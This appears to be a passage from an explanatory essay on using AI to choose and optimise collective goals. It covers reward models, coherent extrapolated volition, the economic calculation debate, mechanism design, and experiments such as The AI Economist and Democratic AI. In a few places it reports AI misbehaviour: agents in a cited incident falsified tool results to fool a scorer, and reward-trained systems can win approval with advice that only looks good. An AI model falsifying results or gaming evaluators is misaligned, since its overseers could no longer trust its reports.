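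Further training can exaggerate a small lead. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, training makes the odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer e^(0.1*β*) to 1, where *β* is the strength of the optimisation. The odds are 2.7 to 1 when *β* is 10 and about 148 to 1 when it is 50. At 148 to 1, almost every city that asks for advice will get the same answer.

The reward model can even go against a unanimous preference. It scores all answers using the same set of features, so fitting it to thousands of other comparisons may make it rank one pair in the wrong order. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) studies the trade-offs of making reward models respect unanimous and majority preferences.

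#### Whose feedback counts

At present, the evaluators whose views count are mostly people the developer hires. Conitzer and colleagues list online work platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork among the ways to recruit them. They suggest choosing evaluators more like members of a citizens' assembly, or letting the people affected elect representatives. Somebody would have to speak for small children and animals. Some evaluators might misreport what they want to sway the result.

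Anthropic and some other developers also use written principles, so they need fewer individual judgments. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that such a constitution raises the same questions about whose principles to include, which conflicts to cover, and how to break ties.

#### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

Conitzer and colleagues propose having several evaluators rank the same answers, then combining their rankings before training with an explicit rule chosen in advance. Different groups could also have their own AI systems. But a national government certainly needs one budget, and Conitzer and colleagues note that it may also need one system for everybody.

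Later work offers a way to handle cycles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative training method, to an old voting rule called maximal lotteries. The rule picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would beat it on average. For the three councillors, each budget would get a one-in-three chance. Halpern and colleagues report that, in a standard model of noisy choices, no other rule limited to anonymous comparisons has a substantially better worst-case guarantee of total welfare. Choosing at random suits a chatbot, which can give different answers to different people, but a council that spends its money on roads after a random draw can't also spend it on hospitals.

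Choosing between two answers also doesn't show how much an evaluator cares. If one option gives every evaluator a benefit of 2, and the other gives half of them 3 and half 1, they split evenly. They might also split evenly if none of them cared. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each evaluator are enough to tell such groups apart. Developers could then maximise the sum of the benefits, their product or something else. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) develops ways to build in objectives other than the sum, and illustrates them with people's preferences about allocating kidneys and charitable food. Such methods are an improvement because they make the choice of objective easier to see and change, but developers still have to make that choice.

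A reward model reflects what its evaluators preferred when they gave their answers, so it does not update automatically when people's values change. If the public later came to care more about flood defences, developers would have to collect new judgments and train the system again. Someone would have to decide how often to do this, and whether old judgments should still count.

### What people would want if they knew more

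People's current opinions may also be a poor guide to what they want. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Following his instruction would not get him the diamond.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. He meant this as a starting point, and the wishes could lead the system to rewrite its own procedure, replace itself or shut down.

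Everyone alive would count, and the programmers would get no extra say. Animals would not count at first, but some, such as chimpanzees, could be included later if that matched people's extrapolated wishes. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, also starts from currently existing humans. Future generations would therefore matter only as much as present people, on reflection, would want them to.

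Yudkowsky suggested that when people's preferences conflict, the system should consider how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The system would need more agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. In the same essay, he downgraded these rules to possible additions, partly because requiring too much agreement could make it hard to correct the programmers' mistakes.

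Letting a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with weak ones requires comparing how strongly each person wants things, so extrapolation doesn't avoid the problem Robbins raised. The programmers would have to build in some way of comparing people before the system could ask for humanity's approval. Yudkowsky wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and accepted that the programmers would choose the starting point.

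The proposal does more than the others to allow for changing values. Yudkowsky wanted the system to anticipate moral progress, so that it could stop practices that people would later regard as they now regard slavery. But he also expected that even a good future would contain something that would horrify people today. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or veto the predicted outcome, but left open whether one would be necessary. Such a judge might veto a good future because it conflicted with the values of their own time, just as a judge from 1800 might well have vetoed the present.

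The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two main problems with the idea: it is very difficult to implement, and people's values might not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

The health ministry's budget shows why convergence matters. Some people may want a low *w* only because they wrongly believe the poorest region already gets more than its share. Extrapolation would correct that belief, and they might change their minds. Others may know all the facts and still think every year of life should count equally. If no amount of reflection would resolve that disagreement, there is no agreed wish for the system to carry out.

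Yudkowsky might not have seen this as a failure. He thought a good outcome would involve a small set of background rules that people could understand, rather than a system that optimised every detail of their lives. People in such a world might still settle their budgets through politics.

Yudkowsky also warned against people using the idea on one another. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper wishes. He thought that different precautions applied to machines, because human judgment about other people's wishes is unreliable and often self-serving. But voters would find it hard to check a superintelligence's account of what their wiser selves want, and they would have good reason to ask for a way to do so.

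### Goodhart's law

Even if everyone agreed on an objective, a system would need a way to measure it. Governments can't observe welfare or learning directly, so they use proxies such as survey answers and exam results. A measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about statistical relationships that broke down when governments relied on them to control the economy.

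Suppose an education ministry has 100 hours of tutoring to allocate and wants pupils to learn as much as possible. In this invented example, marks in the final exam stand for learning, and the pass mark is 50. Twenty weaker pupils are on course for 30 marks, and an hour of tutoring would raise one pupil's result by 2 marks. Another 20 are on course for 45, and an hour would raise one pupil's result by 1 mark. The ministry counts passes because they are easy to explain to the public.

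| Allocation | Hours for weaker pupils | Hours for stronger pupils | Extra passes | Extra marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials split the hours evenly | 50 | 50 | 15 | 150 |
| Optimiser maximises passes | 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Optimiser maximises marks | 100 | 0 | 10 at most | 200 |

A weaker pupil needs 10 hours to pass, and a stronger one needs 5. An optimiser told to maximise passes therefore gives every hour to the stronger group. Compared with the officials' even split, passes rise from 15 to 20, but learning falls from 150 marks to 100 because the weaker pupils, who would have learned the most, get no hours.

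Passes may have been a good measure of learning while nobody was trying very hard to increase them. The officials' even split did reasonably well on both passes and learning because they weren't trying to maximise either. A better optimiser is more likely to find allocations that increase passes without increasing learning.

Reward models are also proxies. A system trained to win evaluators' approval can get it with good advice, or with advice that only looks good in a five-minute read. The second kind becomes easier to produce and harder to detect as the system becomes more capable than the evaluators.

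The ministry could switch its objective from passes to marks, and the weaker pupils would get the tutoring. The optimiser might then find that drilling pupils on old exam papers raises marks faster than teaching them the subject. Officials would have to notice this and change the objective again, which they could do only if the system still allowed it.

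## Whether a central optimiser could plan an economy

Suppose a government has settled its objective and found a measure of it that remains reliable when used as a target. Someone must then find the plan that scores highest, in an economy where millions of products compete for the same labour, steel and electricity. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a central planner could do this. People did calculations by hand when the argument began, so parts of it look very different now.

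### A plan for two products

Imagine a town that makes only beds and tables. A bed takes 2 units of labour and 1 of steel, and a table takes 1 of labour and 2 of steel. The town has 100 units of labour and 80 of steel. Its planners value a bed at 3 points and a table at 2, so for *x* beds and *y* tables they want to maximise

3*x* + 2*y*

while keeping 2*x* + *y* at or below 100 for labour, and *x* + 2*y* at or below 80 for steel. Mathematicians call this a linear programme, because the objective and the limits are all weighted sums. The best plan is 40 beds and 20 tables, which uses up both resources and scores 160. If the town made only beds, it would run out of labour after 50 and score 150.

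The solution also gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much the best score would rise if the town had one more unit of it. The shadow price is 4/3 for labour and 1/3 for steel. With 101 units of labour, the town would make 2/3 more of a bed and 1/3 less of a table, gaining 2 points and losing 2/3, for a net gain of 4/3.

Shadow prices let people make small decisions without looking at the whole plan. Suppose a manager wants to make a lamp that takes one unit of labour and one of steel. Together, those units are worth 5/3 points elsewhere, so the lamp is worth making only if it scores more than that. After a large change, such as the loss of half the steel, the planners may have to solve the problem again.

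If the planners instead value a bed at 1 point and a table at 3, the best plan becomes no beds and 40 tables. Steel's shadow price rises to 3/2, and labour's falls to zero because 60 units of labour are now unused. The town has the same workers and steel as before, and only the weights have changed. Shadow prices depend on the weights, so the planners cannot use them to choose the weights.

In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) notes that Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who pioneered this method, avoided weights by fixing the proportions of goods in advance. Two beds for every table gives 40 beds and 20 tables again, while equal numbers give about 27 of each. But somebody has to choose the proportions, and Shalizi doubts that any person could have real preferences about millions of goods. Citizens could vote on a summary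 of the plan, but officials would have to fill in the details, and those choices also express preferences. Markets also weight people's wants, by how much money they can spend.

### From Mises to Lange

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation In The Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). Wikipedia's entry on the article traces it to a lecture he gave in reply to Otto Neurath, who thought central planning was feasible. Mises argued that if the government owned all the machines and materials, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no prices. Suppose planners can build a bridge with 1,000 tons of steel, or with 600 tons and far more labour. Without market prices, they would know how much steel and labour each method needs but couldn't tell which costs less.

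Socialists could answer with the work of the economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone, who had already shown that a set of equations could describe a socialist economy in balance, and that solving them would give the missing prices. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice.

In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board find prices by trial and error. The board would start with any prices, then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. If factories ordered 120 tons of steel at a price of 10 and mills offered only 100, the board might try 11. It would stop when orders matched supply, and it would not need to write down any equations.

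Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from solving the equations to getting the data. He accepted that finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the facts, but said that no mind does. The facts are scattered among millions of people, and prices let those people coordinate without anyone collecting the facts in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise without needing to know about the mine.

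Prices convey less information than this example implies. Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) point out in *Against Hayek* that a firm would respond differently to a temporary strike than to a mine running out of ore, so it needs to know why a price has changed. Firms also get information from their orders and inventories.

Kantorovich's work weakened Mises's original claim. An essay from C4SS, an anarchist think tank, dates his first formulation to 1939, when he had to plan production for the plywood industry. Planners with shadow prices for steel and labour can compare the two bridges without a market. Defenders of Mises reply that computing is different from economic calculation. Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* argues that the cost of using steel for a bridge depends on what people would have preferred to do with it, which they reveal by trading. This is a fair point about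 where the weights come from, but it does not show that rational planning without markets is impossible in principle.

In 1967 Lange said that if he were rewriting his essay, his answer to Hayek and Robbins would be "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. He thought computers would be especially useful for long-term investment, because today's prices can't reflect conditions that the investment will change. For example, nobody wanted a television set before there was a television industry. But he accepted that some problems would be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts against what people bought.

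Lange answered the 1930s objection about solving the equations, but not Hayek's later objection about where the numbers in them would come from. He also didn't explain why people would report those numbers honestly.

### Solving the equations

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove. He also quoted a Soviet economist's estimate, repeated in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, that the world's entire population would need millions of years to solve the equations for Ukraine's plan alone.

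Shalizi estimated how long a computer would take to plan an economy. The best general methods for solving linear programmes take a number of steps that grows roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of variables. He generously assumed that a desktop computer could handle 12 million variables in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same coat in two places as two products. With a thousand places, there would be 12 billion variables. The number of steps would increase by a factor of 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, so the calculation would take about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

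One reader of Shalizi's essay replied that a supercomputer 50,000 times as fast would finish the calculation in a week. That assumes the work can easily be split among many processors. Shalizi doubted this, because almost every product competes with the others for labour. Still, estimates like his go out of date quickly. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that one production planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, because both algorithms and computers had improved.

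Cockshott and Cottrell, who support planning, claim that the problem was already solvable. In their example, planners want to supply consumers with 20,000 tons of coal and 1,000 tons of bread. Bread needs corn and coal, coal needs iron and more coal, and iron needs coal. The planners add up these inputs, then the inputs to the inputs, and after about 20 rounds the totals settle at 34,896 tons of coal, 3,708 of iron and 1,667 of corn. An ordinary computer from 2004 ran the same kind of calculation for a million products in 68 seconds. Cockshott and Cottrell estimate that 10 million products with 2,000 inputs each would take about an hour.

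The calculation can be this fast because most products need few inputs. Steelmaking, for example, uses no yogurt (P2P Foundation, *Labour Algorithms*). But Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, objects that Cockshott's method only adds up what a plan requires after someone has chosen it. If the planners of the imaginary town entered 40 beds and 20 tables, the method would calculate that they needed 100 units of labour and 80 of steel, but not whether 40 and 20 was the best combination or which of two ways of making a bed was better.

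Shalizi is right that these are different problems. Cockshott and Cottrell partly answer him, because they would keep a market for consumer goods and base their targets on what people buy. They also say that more sophisticated algorithms, which allocate existing equipment, take about as long.

Another dispute shows how much such estimates depend on the method. The economist Lucas Engelhardt calculated that the best supercomputers of 2013 would take 10^19 years to divide 80,000 goods among 6 billion people in a way that maximised their total utility. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, used a simpler procedure. It starts with equal shares, then repeatedly moves each good from people who would gain less than average from a little more of it to those who would gain more. He tested it on smaller cases and estimated that Engelhardt's would take about five minutes. Cottrell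 also called the problem absurd, because no planner could know the utility functions of 6 billion people.

Real economies are harder to optimise than linear programmes because many activities have fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a plane, a crew and fuel even if it carries a single passenger, so planners can't assume that a half-full flight costs half as much. There is no general method for exactly solving large problems with many such costs in a reasonable time. Planners could look for a good plan instead of a perfect one, as airlines do. Markets don't find the perfect plan either, and Cockshott and Cottrell argue that if the economists' ideal equilibrium is too hard for a computer to find, it is also too hard for millions of traders.

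Some critics argue that planning is impossible for any computer, however fast. *The Political Economy of Complexity* (2022) claims that socialist planning is non-computable. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) defines a planning problem that is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer for every conceivable economy, but it explicitly does not rule out an omniscient planner. Planners also need to solve the problem for only one economy, and an undecidable problem can have many solvable cases.

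### What people know only by acting

Even some supporters of planning take Hayek's 1945 argument from knowledge more seriously than the objection about computation. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) argues that computation should no longer be an issue but calls the argument from knowledge "still very valid".

Hayek had in mind things like a machine standing idle, a worker with an unused skill, or a ship about to sail half empty. Someone on the spot can act on such facts at once. Official statistics usually leave out these details because they combine things that differ in location and quality.

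Much of this knowledge is now in databases. Cockshott and Cottrell note that airlines have listed their seats in central booking systems since the 1970s. They add that nobody knows all the parts that go into an Airbus A340, because the list is too long for anyone to remember and exists only in a database. A planner with access to every firm's records could see far more than Hayek thought possible.

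Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Suppose a baker runs short of butter in March and could not have said in January what she would do about it. She tries oil in her croissants, finds that they don't sell, and switches to bread. A planner could get this answer from her records only after she had acted. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), a restatement of Hayek's view, adds that conditions keep changing, so even knowledge that a planner can collect may arrive too late.

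New products are a large part of this problem. Another reader of Shalizi's essay remarked that the Soviet list of 12 million products did not contain an iPad. Martinelli (2024) argues in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* that abolishing markets would abolish entrepreneurs, and that no AI could recreate them. This seems too strong, because an AI system could invent products, try them in a few shops and drop the ones nobody wanted. Markets can't price things that don't exist either, so banks and investors already have to decide which ideas to fund. But the trials would work only if customers were free to refuse the products and different people could try ideas that the planner thought were bad, so the planned economy would contain something very like a market.

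*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) used a computer simulation to compare a planner with markets in an invented economy of 150 sectors. The planner's average loss of welfare was 0.10, against 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. But as Fernández Salguero stresses, the design favoured the planner, so the result doesn't settle whether a central optimiser could plan an economy. The planner had the full table of what each sector needs from the others, which is most of what Hayek said no planner would have. In a typical run, about 41% of the sectors had no firms, so the market could hardly have supplied their products.

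### Why people misreport

A planner also depends on information from people who have reasons to lie. Suppose the town in the first example has 130 units of labour, but the managers report 100 because they want an easier target. The computer returns 40 beds and 20 tables, which is the best plan for 100 units. With honest figures, the best plan would be 60 beds and 10 tables, which scores 200 instead of 160.

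Soviet managers who beat one year's target could expect a higher one the next year, so many hid capacity and hoarded materials. Shalizi thinks there is no good mathematical way to deal with people lying to planners, though economists have found some partial solutions in a field called mechanism design.

#### Votes

People can also misreport what they want. In the earlier example with 23 voters, roads beat schools by 25 points to 24 in the Borda count. Four of those voters liked hospitals best and roads least. If two of them had pretended to like schools best, schools would have won with 26 points, an outcome they preferred to roads.

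In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem is very general. Their result covers any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings, provided at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. If nobody can ever gain by giving a false ranking under such a rule, it is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

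The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply when preferences have a simple pattern. If each voter names a tax rate and the middle one wins, a voter who wants 45% can't raise a result of 30% by asking for 90%. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use chance, such as drawing one ballot from a hat. But a whole budget involves many amounts rather than one, and few people would want a randomly drawn ballot to decide it.

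#### Payments

Honest reporting is easier to achieve when people can pay. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism chooses the option with the highest total reported value, then charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others.

Suppose three towns must share either a clinic or a bus line. Ashton values the clinic at 60 million more than the bus line. Barton and Colby prefer the bus line, by 40 million and 30 million respectively, so it wins by 70 to 60. Without Barton, the clinic would have won by 60 to 30, so Barton pays the difference of 30 million. Without Colby, the clinic would have won by 60 to 40, so Colby pays 20 million. Ashton pays nothing, because its report didn't change the result.

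Lying doesn't help any town that acts alone. If Ashton claimed 100 million, it would get the clinic but pay 70 million for something worth 60 million to it. If Barton claimed a billion, it would still pay 30 million.

Getting honest claims this way costs the towns 50 million between them, and the ministry generally can't return all of it without giving them a new reason to lie. The mechanism also fails if towns conspire. If Barton and Colby each claim a billion, either claim alone would be enough for the bus line to win, so neither town changes the result and neither pays anything. This would work even if the clinic were worth 200 million to Ashton. And because the mechanism measures value in money, a poor town that badly needs a clinic may lose to a rich one that only mildly wants a bus line.

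Charging everyone correctly requires finding the best plan with all the participants, then finding it again with each participant left out in turn. The Soviet Union had close to 50,000 industrial establishments, so a mechanism covering all of them would need about 50,000 extra plans. If the plans were only approximately optimal, some managers might gain by lying.

### Soviet networks and Chilean telex machines

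The Soviet Union never tried the kind of planning Kantorovich had in mind. Its planners mostly balanced supply and use by hand, one group of products at a time. Raising the target for steel meant raising the target for coal, which in turn took more steel. Planners seldom had time for the 20 rounds of adjustment that even the bread and coal example needs. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) reports that one Soviet researcher spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling.

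The most ambitious proposal came from Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kyiv. From 1962 he promoted a national network, later known as OGAS, with a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local terminals. The network would collect economic data and help officials use it for planning. It would have been extremely expensive, and the finance ministry and the statistical agency competed for control of the project. In 1970 the Politburo refused to fund the full network. Ministries and factories built separate computer systems instead, many of which couldn't exchange data.

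OGAS therefore failed before anyone could find out whether it would work. The Soviet record is strong evidence about misreporting and bad data but weak evidence about what good computers could do with honest figures. It also shows that officials may block a planning system because it would reveal what they are doing or take over their work.

Chile built more of its system. Salvador Allende's socialist government had nationalised many companies, and in 1971 it invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run them. His Project Cybersyn linked factories to Santiago by telex, a network of machines for sending typed messages. A program checked figures such as output and absenteeism for unusual changes. It alerted the factory first, and higher officials heard of the problem only if the factory didn't fix it in time. Beer's team also began an economic simulator and built a futuristic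 control room, but the room never went into regular use.

The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike to weaken the government. Officials used it to find out which roads were open and where supplies were short, and to direct the trucks they still had. The network helped people exchange messages quickly, but no optimiser chose the allocation. Fernández Salguero therefore describes Cybersyn as a system of feedback with human decisions, not as proof that anyone could centrally optimise a national economy. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project, so there is little other evidence of what it could do.

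### What a superintelligence would change

A superintelligence would probably remove most of the difficulty of computing a plan. Its plan would only have to be better than what people get now, not perfect, and it could invent better algorithms as well as run existing ones faster.

One counterargument is that AI also makes the economy harder to plan. Marginal Revolution's *Will an AI Ever Be Able To Centrally Plan an Economy?* (2018) accepts that a modern computer might have run a small economy of 1800. But it argues that firms and individuals now use AI too, so a planner would have to predict the decisions of other systems about as clever as itself, and more computing power would never let it catch up. This is convincing if many AI systems have similar ability, but it fails if one system is far ahead of the rest or if the planner controls the others. Either case would mean an enormous concentration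 of power, which is primarily a political problem.

Economists disagree about how far AI weakens the argument from knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. Goldfarb's comment on their work, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, explains that AI can capture what local staff know from experience, pass it to headquarters and help headquarters process more of it, so there is less need to leave decisions to the people on the spot. Acemoglu (2023) calls "AI socialism" an interesting thought experiment but a superficial critique of Hayek. Davidson accepts that AI can help people overcome the limits of their own reasoning but denies that it makes central planning viable.

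Large firms already planned a great deal before AI. Shalizi borrows the economist Herbert Simon's image of a visitor from Mars who sees firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the landscape is green, in capitalist countries as well as in the Soviet Union. But a firm has a simple objective, profit, and it buys and sells at prices that it mostly doesn't set. If it plans badly, it loses customers to other firms. A single planner for the whole economy would have none of these aids. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, AI will make the green areas bigger, but they will still be far from covering the whole economy as one.

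Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* quotes the Chinese legal scholar Feng Xiang, who warned in The Washington Post in 2018 that AI under market control would lead to mass unemployment and an oligopoly of "data billionaires". He suggested that China's socialist market economy might offer an alternative. If AI allocated resources rationally using big data, and strong feedback loops replaced the market's invisible hand, he wrote, "a planned economy that actually works could at last be achievable".

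The Quillette article replies that machine learning copes badly with anything unlike its training data, but by definition this would not apply to a superintelligence. It argues more convincingly that errors are easier to correct when many people try different things, because others can copy what works and one bad decision does limited damage. Even the best possible planner, it argues, would do well to split into copies that specialise in local conditions. The article also doubts that a one-party state would get honest feedback, since people there are afraid to criticise policy. Feng's proposal depends on such feedback, so people would have to be able to say that the plan is bad.

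A superintelligence could catch many of the lies that defeated Soviet planners. It could compare a factory's reported capacity with its electricity use, deliveries and satellite images, and would probably soon discover a manager hiding 30 units of labour. If AI systems ran the factories, their reports would need checking too, because agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified tool results to fool a scorer.

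It is much harder to check what people say they want. Like Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies however intelligent the system running the rule is. A system could stop asking people and infer their wishes from their behaviour. But if it allocated music school places by how much time children spent practising, many children would start practising where the system could hear them once their parents found out.

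## What happened when algorithms allocated money and services

Nobody has yet let an optimiser plan a whole economy, but researchers have built AI systems that set taxes and divide money in games. Governments have used simpler algorithms to recover welfare payments, look for fraud and match kidney donors with patients.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

High taxes reduce inequality but can also discourage work, so a tax planner has to balance equality against productivity. Economists often start from a formula that Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. It gives the tax rate on the next unit of income for someone who earns *z*:

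rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

*G* is the weight the planner puts on an extra unit of money for people who earn more than *z*, compared with the average person. *a* describes how quickly the number of earners falls as income rises above *z*, and *e* measures how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. If *G* is 0.4, *a* is 2 and *e* is 0.5, the rate is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. A planner who gave those high earners no weight would set *G* to 0 and charge 50%. Somebody therefore has to choose the weights before the formula can be used to calculate a rate.

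Saez's formula also assumes a single tax period and no trade between people. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates an economy with ten tax years, in which workers walk around a map, collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Each worker is a neural network that learns by trial and error to earn money without working too hard. Another network, the planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

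The workers and the planner learn at the same time, which makes training unstable. A change in taxes affects which work is worth doing, and the workers' reactions change which taxes are best. The researchers dealt with this by starting without taxes, introducing them gradually, and having both sides keep trying some random actions.

With four workers, the planner's taxes beat Saez's by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity, and by 8% on total welfare with extra weight for people on low incomes. *The AI Economist* (2021), a preprint of the same work, reported smaller gains with ten workers, of 2% on one measure and 8.6% on the other.

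The workers learned to game the taxes by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins earned each year and 20% above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax, but someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 60. The planner's taxes still did better than Saez's, but the simulated workers could not hide their income, as real taxpayers sometimes do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of the tax systems depends on the welfare function and on the assumption that the simulation includes every way people would respond.

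*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, included a test on people. The researchers recruited Americans online and put them in groups of four, where each could earn a bonus of up to 10 dollars. Some games had no taxes, and others used US federal rates, Saez's rates or one of the AI planner's schedules. The researchers removed trading because they couldn't design a usable way for people to do it. They also cut the income brackets to a third of their size because people earned less than the simulated workers.

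In simulations, this version of the planner had beaten Saez's tax rates by 16% on equality multiplied by productivity. When 58 people played 51 games, the two scored about the same, and the AI's tax schedule was significantly better only than having no taxes. In a second batch of 60 games, it beat all the alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to players who end up with less money. This comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the researchers hadn't calculated Saez's rates to maximise that exact measure. People also used tactics that the simulated workers hadn't learned, such as blocking access to wood and stone or trapping one another in corners.

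Later work has not clearly improved on this. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to play up to 100 workers with invented biographies, including an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The same model also played the planner that proposed the taxes. The researchers claim in their abstract to have improved on Saez's solutions, but in their introduction they describe the welfare as similar. The results also depended on the planner's instructions. In one test it reached 84.9% of the best achievable welfare, but only 63% after the researchers removed the advice to settle on the best rates it had found. The model also cast the workers' yearly votes on whether to replace the planner.

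### Redistribution by vote

Zheng and colleagues chose their planner's objective themselves. At the AI company DeepMind, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a system to win votes instead (*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

Four people played an investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller amount, though in some games all four received 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a "referee" divided it among the players by some rule.

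Suppose the richest player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 4 each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Three standard rules would divide it like this:

| Rule | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

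Equal shares let people profit from contributing nothing, and contributions fell over time. Paying people according to how many coins they contributed preserved the initial inequality. Under the third rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute more, but the richest did not.

The researchers used records of earlier games to train "virtual players" that behaved and voted like people. They then trained the AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes from the virtual players. Its rule resembled the third one but was harsher on free riders, giving almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half their coins.

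New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under an alternative, and voted for the rule they wanted to play under again.

| Alternative | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely rational virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

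The human referees were former players who had about an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave too little to poorer players who contributed generously. In the most unequal games, where the richest player had 10 coins and the others had 2, the AI's rule won 47.4% of the vote against the third rule, which was too close to show which rule players preferred.

To win, the rule trained on rational players favoured the poorer majority and neglected the richest player. But real players who were rich contributed less in response, which left everyone worse off. The others needed the richest player's money, which gave that player some protection from the majority. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour majorities over minorities.

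### A shared pool

Much of the same team then changed the objective from votes to money. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) gave groups of four a common pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager handed out some of the pool, and players chose how much to return and kept the rest. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit. If the pool ran out, the game ended.

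When the manager gave everyone equal amounts, people kept too much and the pool usually collapsed. Only 5% of these games reached the 40th round with all four players still receiving something. When it paid people in proportion to what they had returned, 60% of games lasted that long, but never with all four players still receiving something. Anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on, and often only one player was left drawing from the pool.

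When an AI system trained to maximise the players' total earnings ran the pool, 65% of games lasted to the end, and 55% of those still had all four players. Players earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule. The system cut off players who returned too little, usually for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It also divided the pool more equally when it was full.

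This behaviour was hard to explain to players, so the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule divides a fraction *w* of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what people returned, where

*w* = (pool / 200)²²

At 180 units, only about 10% goes out in equal shares, compared with about 57% at 195 units. In the first comparison, the simple rule did about as well as the AI. Players later earned more under a retrained AI, but their earnings were less equal, and they clearly preferred the simple rule. They considered it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

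The players knew how the simple rule worked, so they may have liked the explanation as much as the outcomes. A government would have similar reasons to prefer a slightly worse rule that people can understand and check. The researchers concluded that machine learning should inform policymakers rather than replace them. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the harder case of people sharing many overlapping local pools.

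### From a game to a country

Democratic AI is the best evidence so far that people will vote for a machine's way of sharing money, but it is weak evidence that they would want a machine to govern them or that a machine would govern well.

The players were strangers who spent less than half an hour together and were paid at most £8. The game included no families, jobs or grievances from earlier games, and the researchers decided at random who was rich. The players could not organise, lobby the referee or move to another game. The virtual players predicted their behaviour well partly because the situation was so simple.

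The players had also tried both rules before they voted, whereas a country can't try two tax systems for ten years each and then go back and choose one. Unlike a real election, the vote was partly a lottery. If three of the four players chose rule A, they had a 75% chance of playing the last rounds under it.

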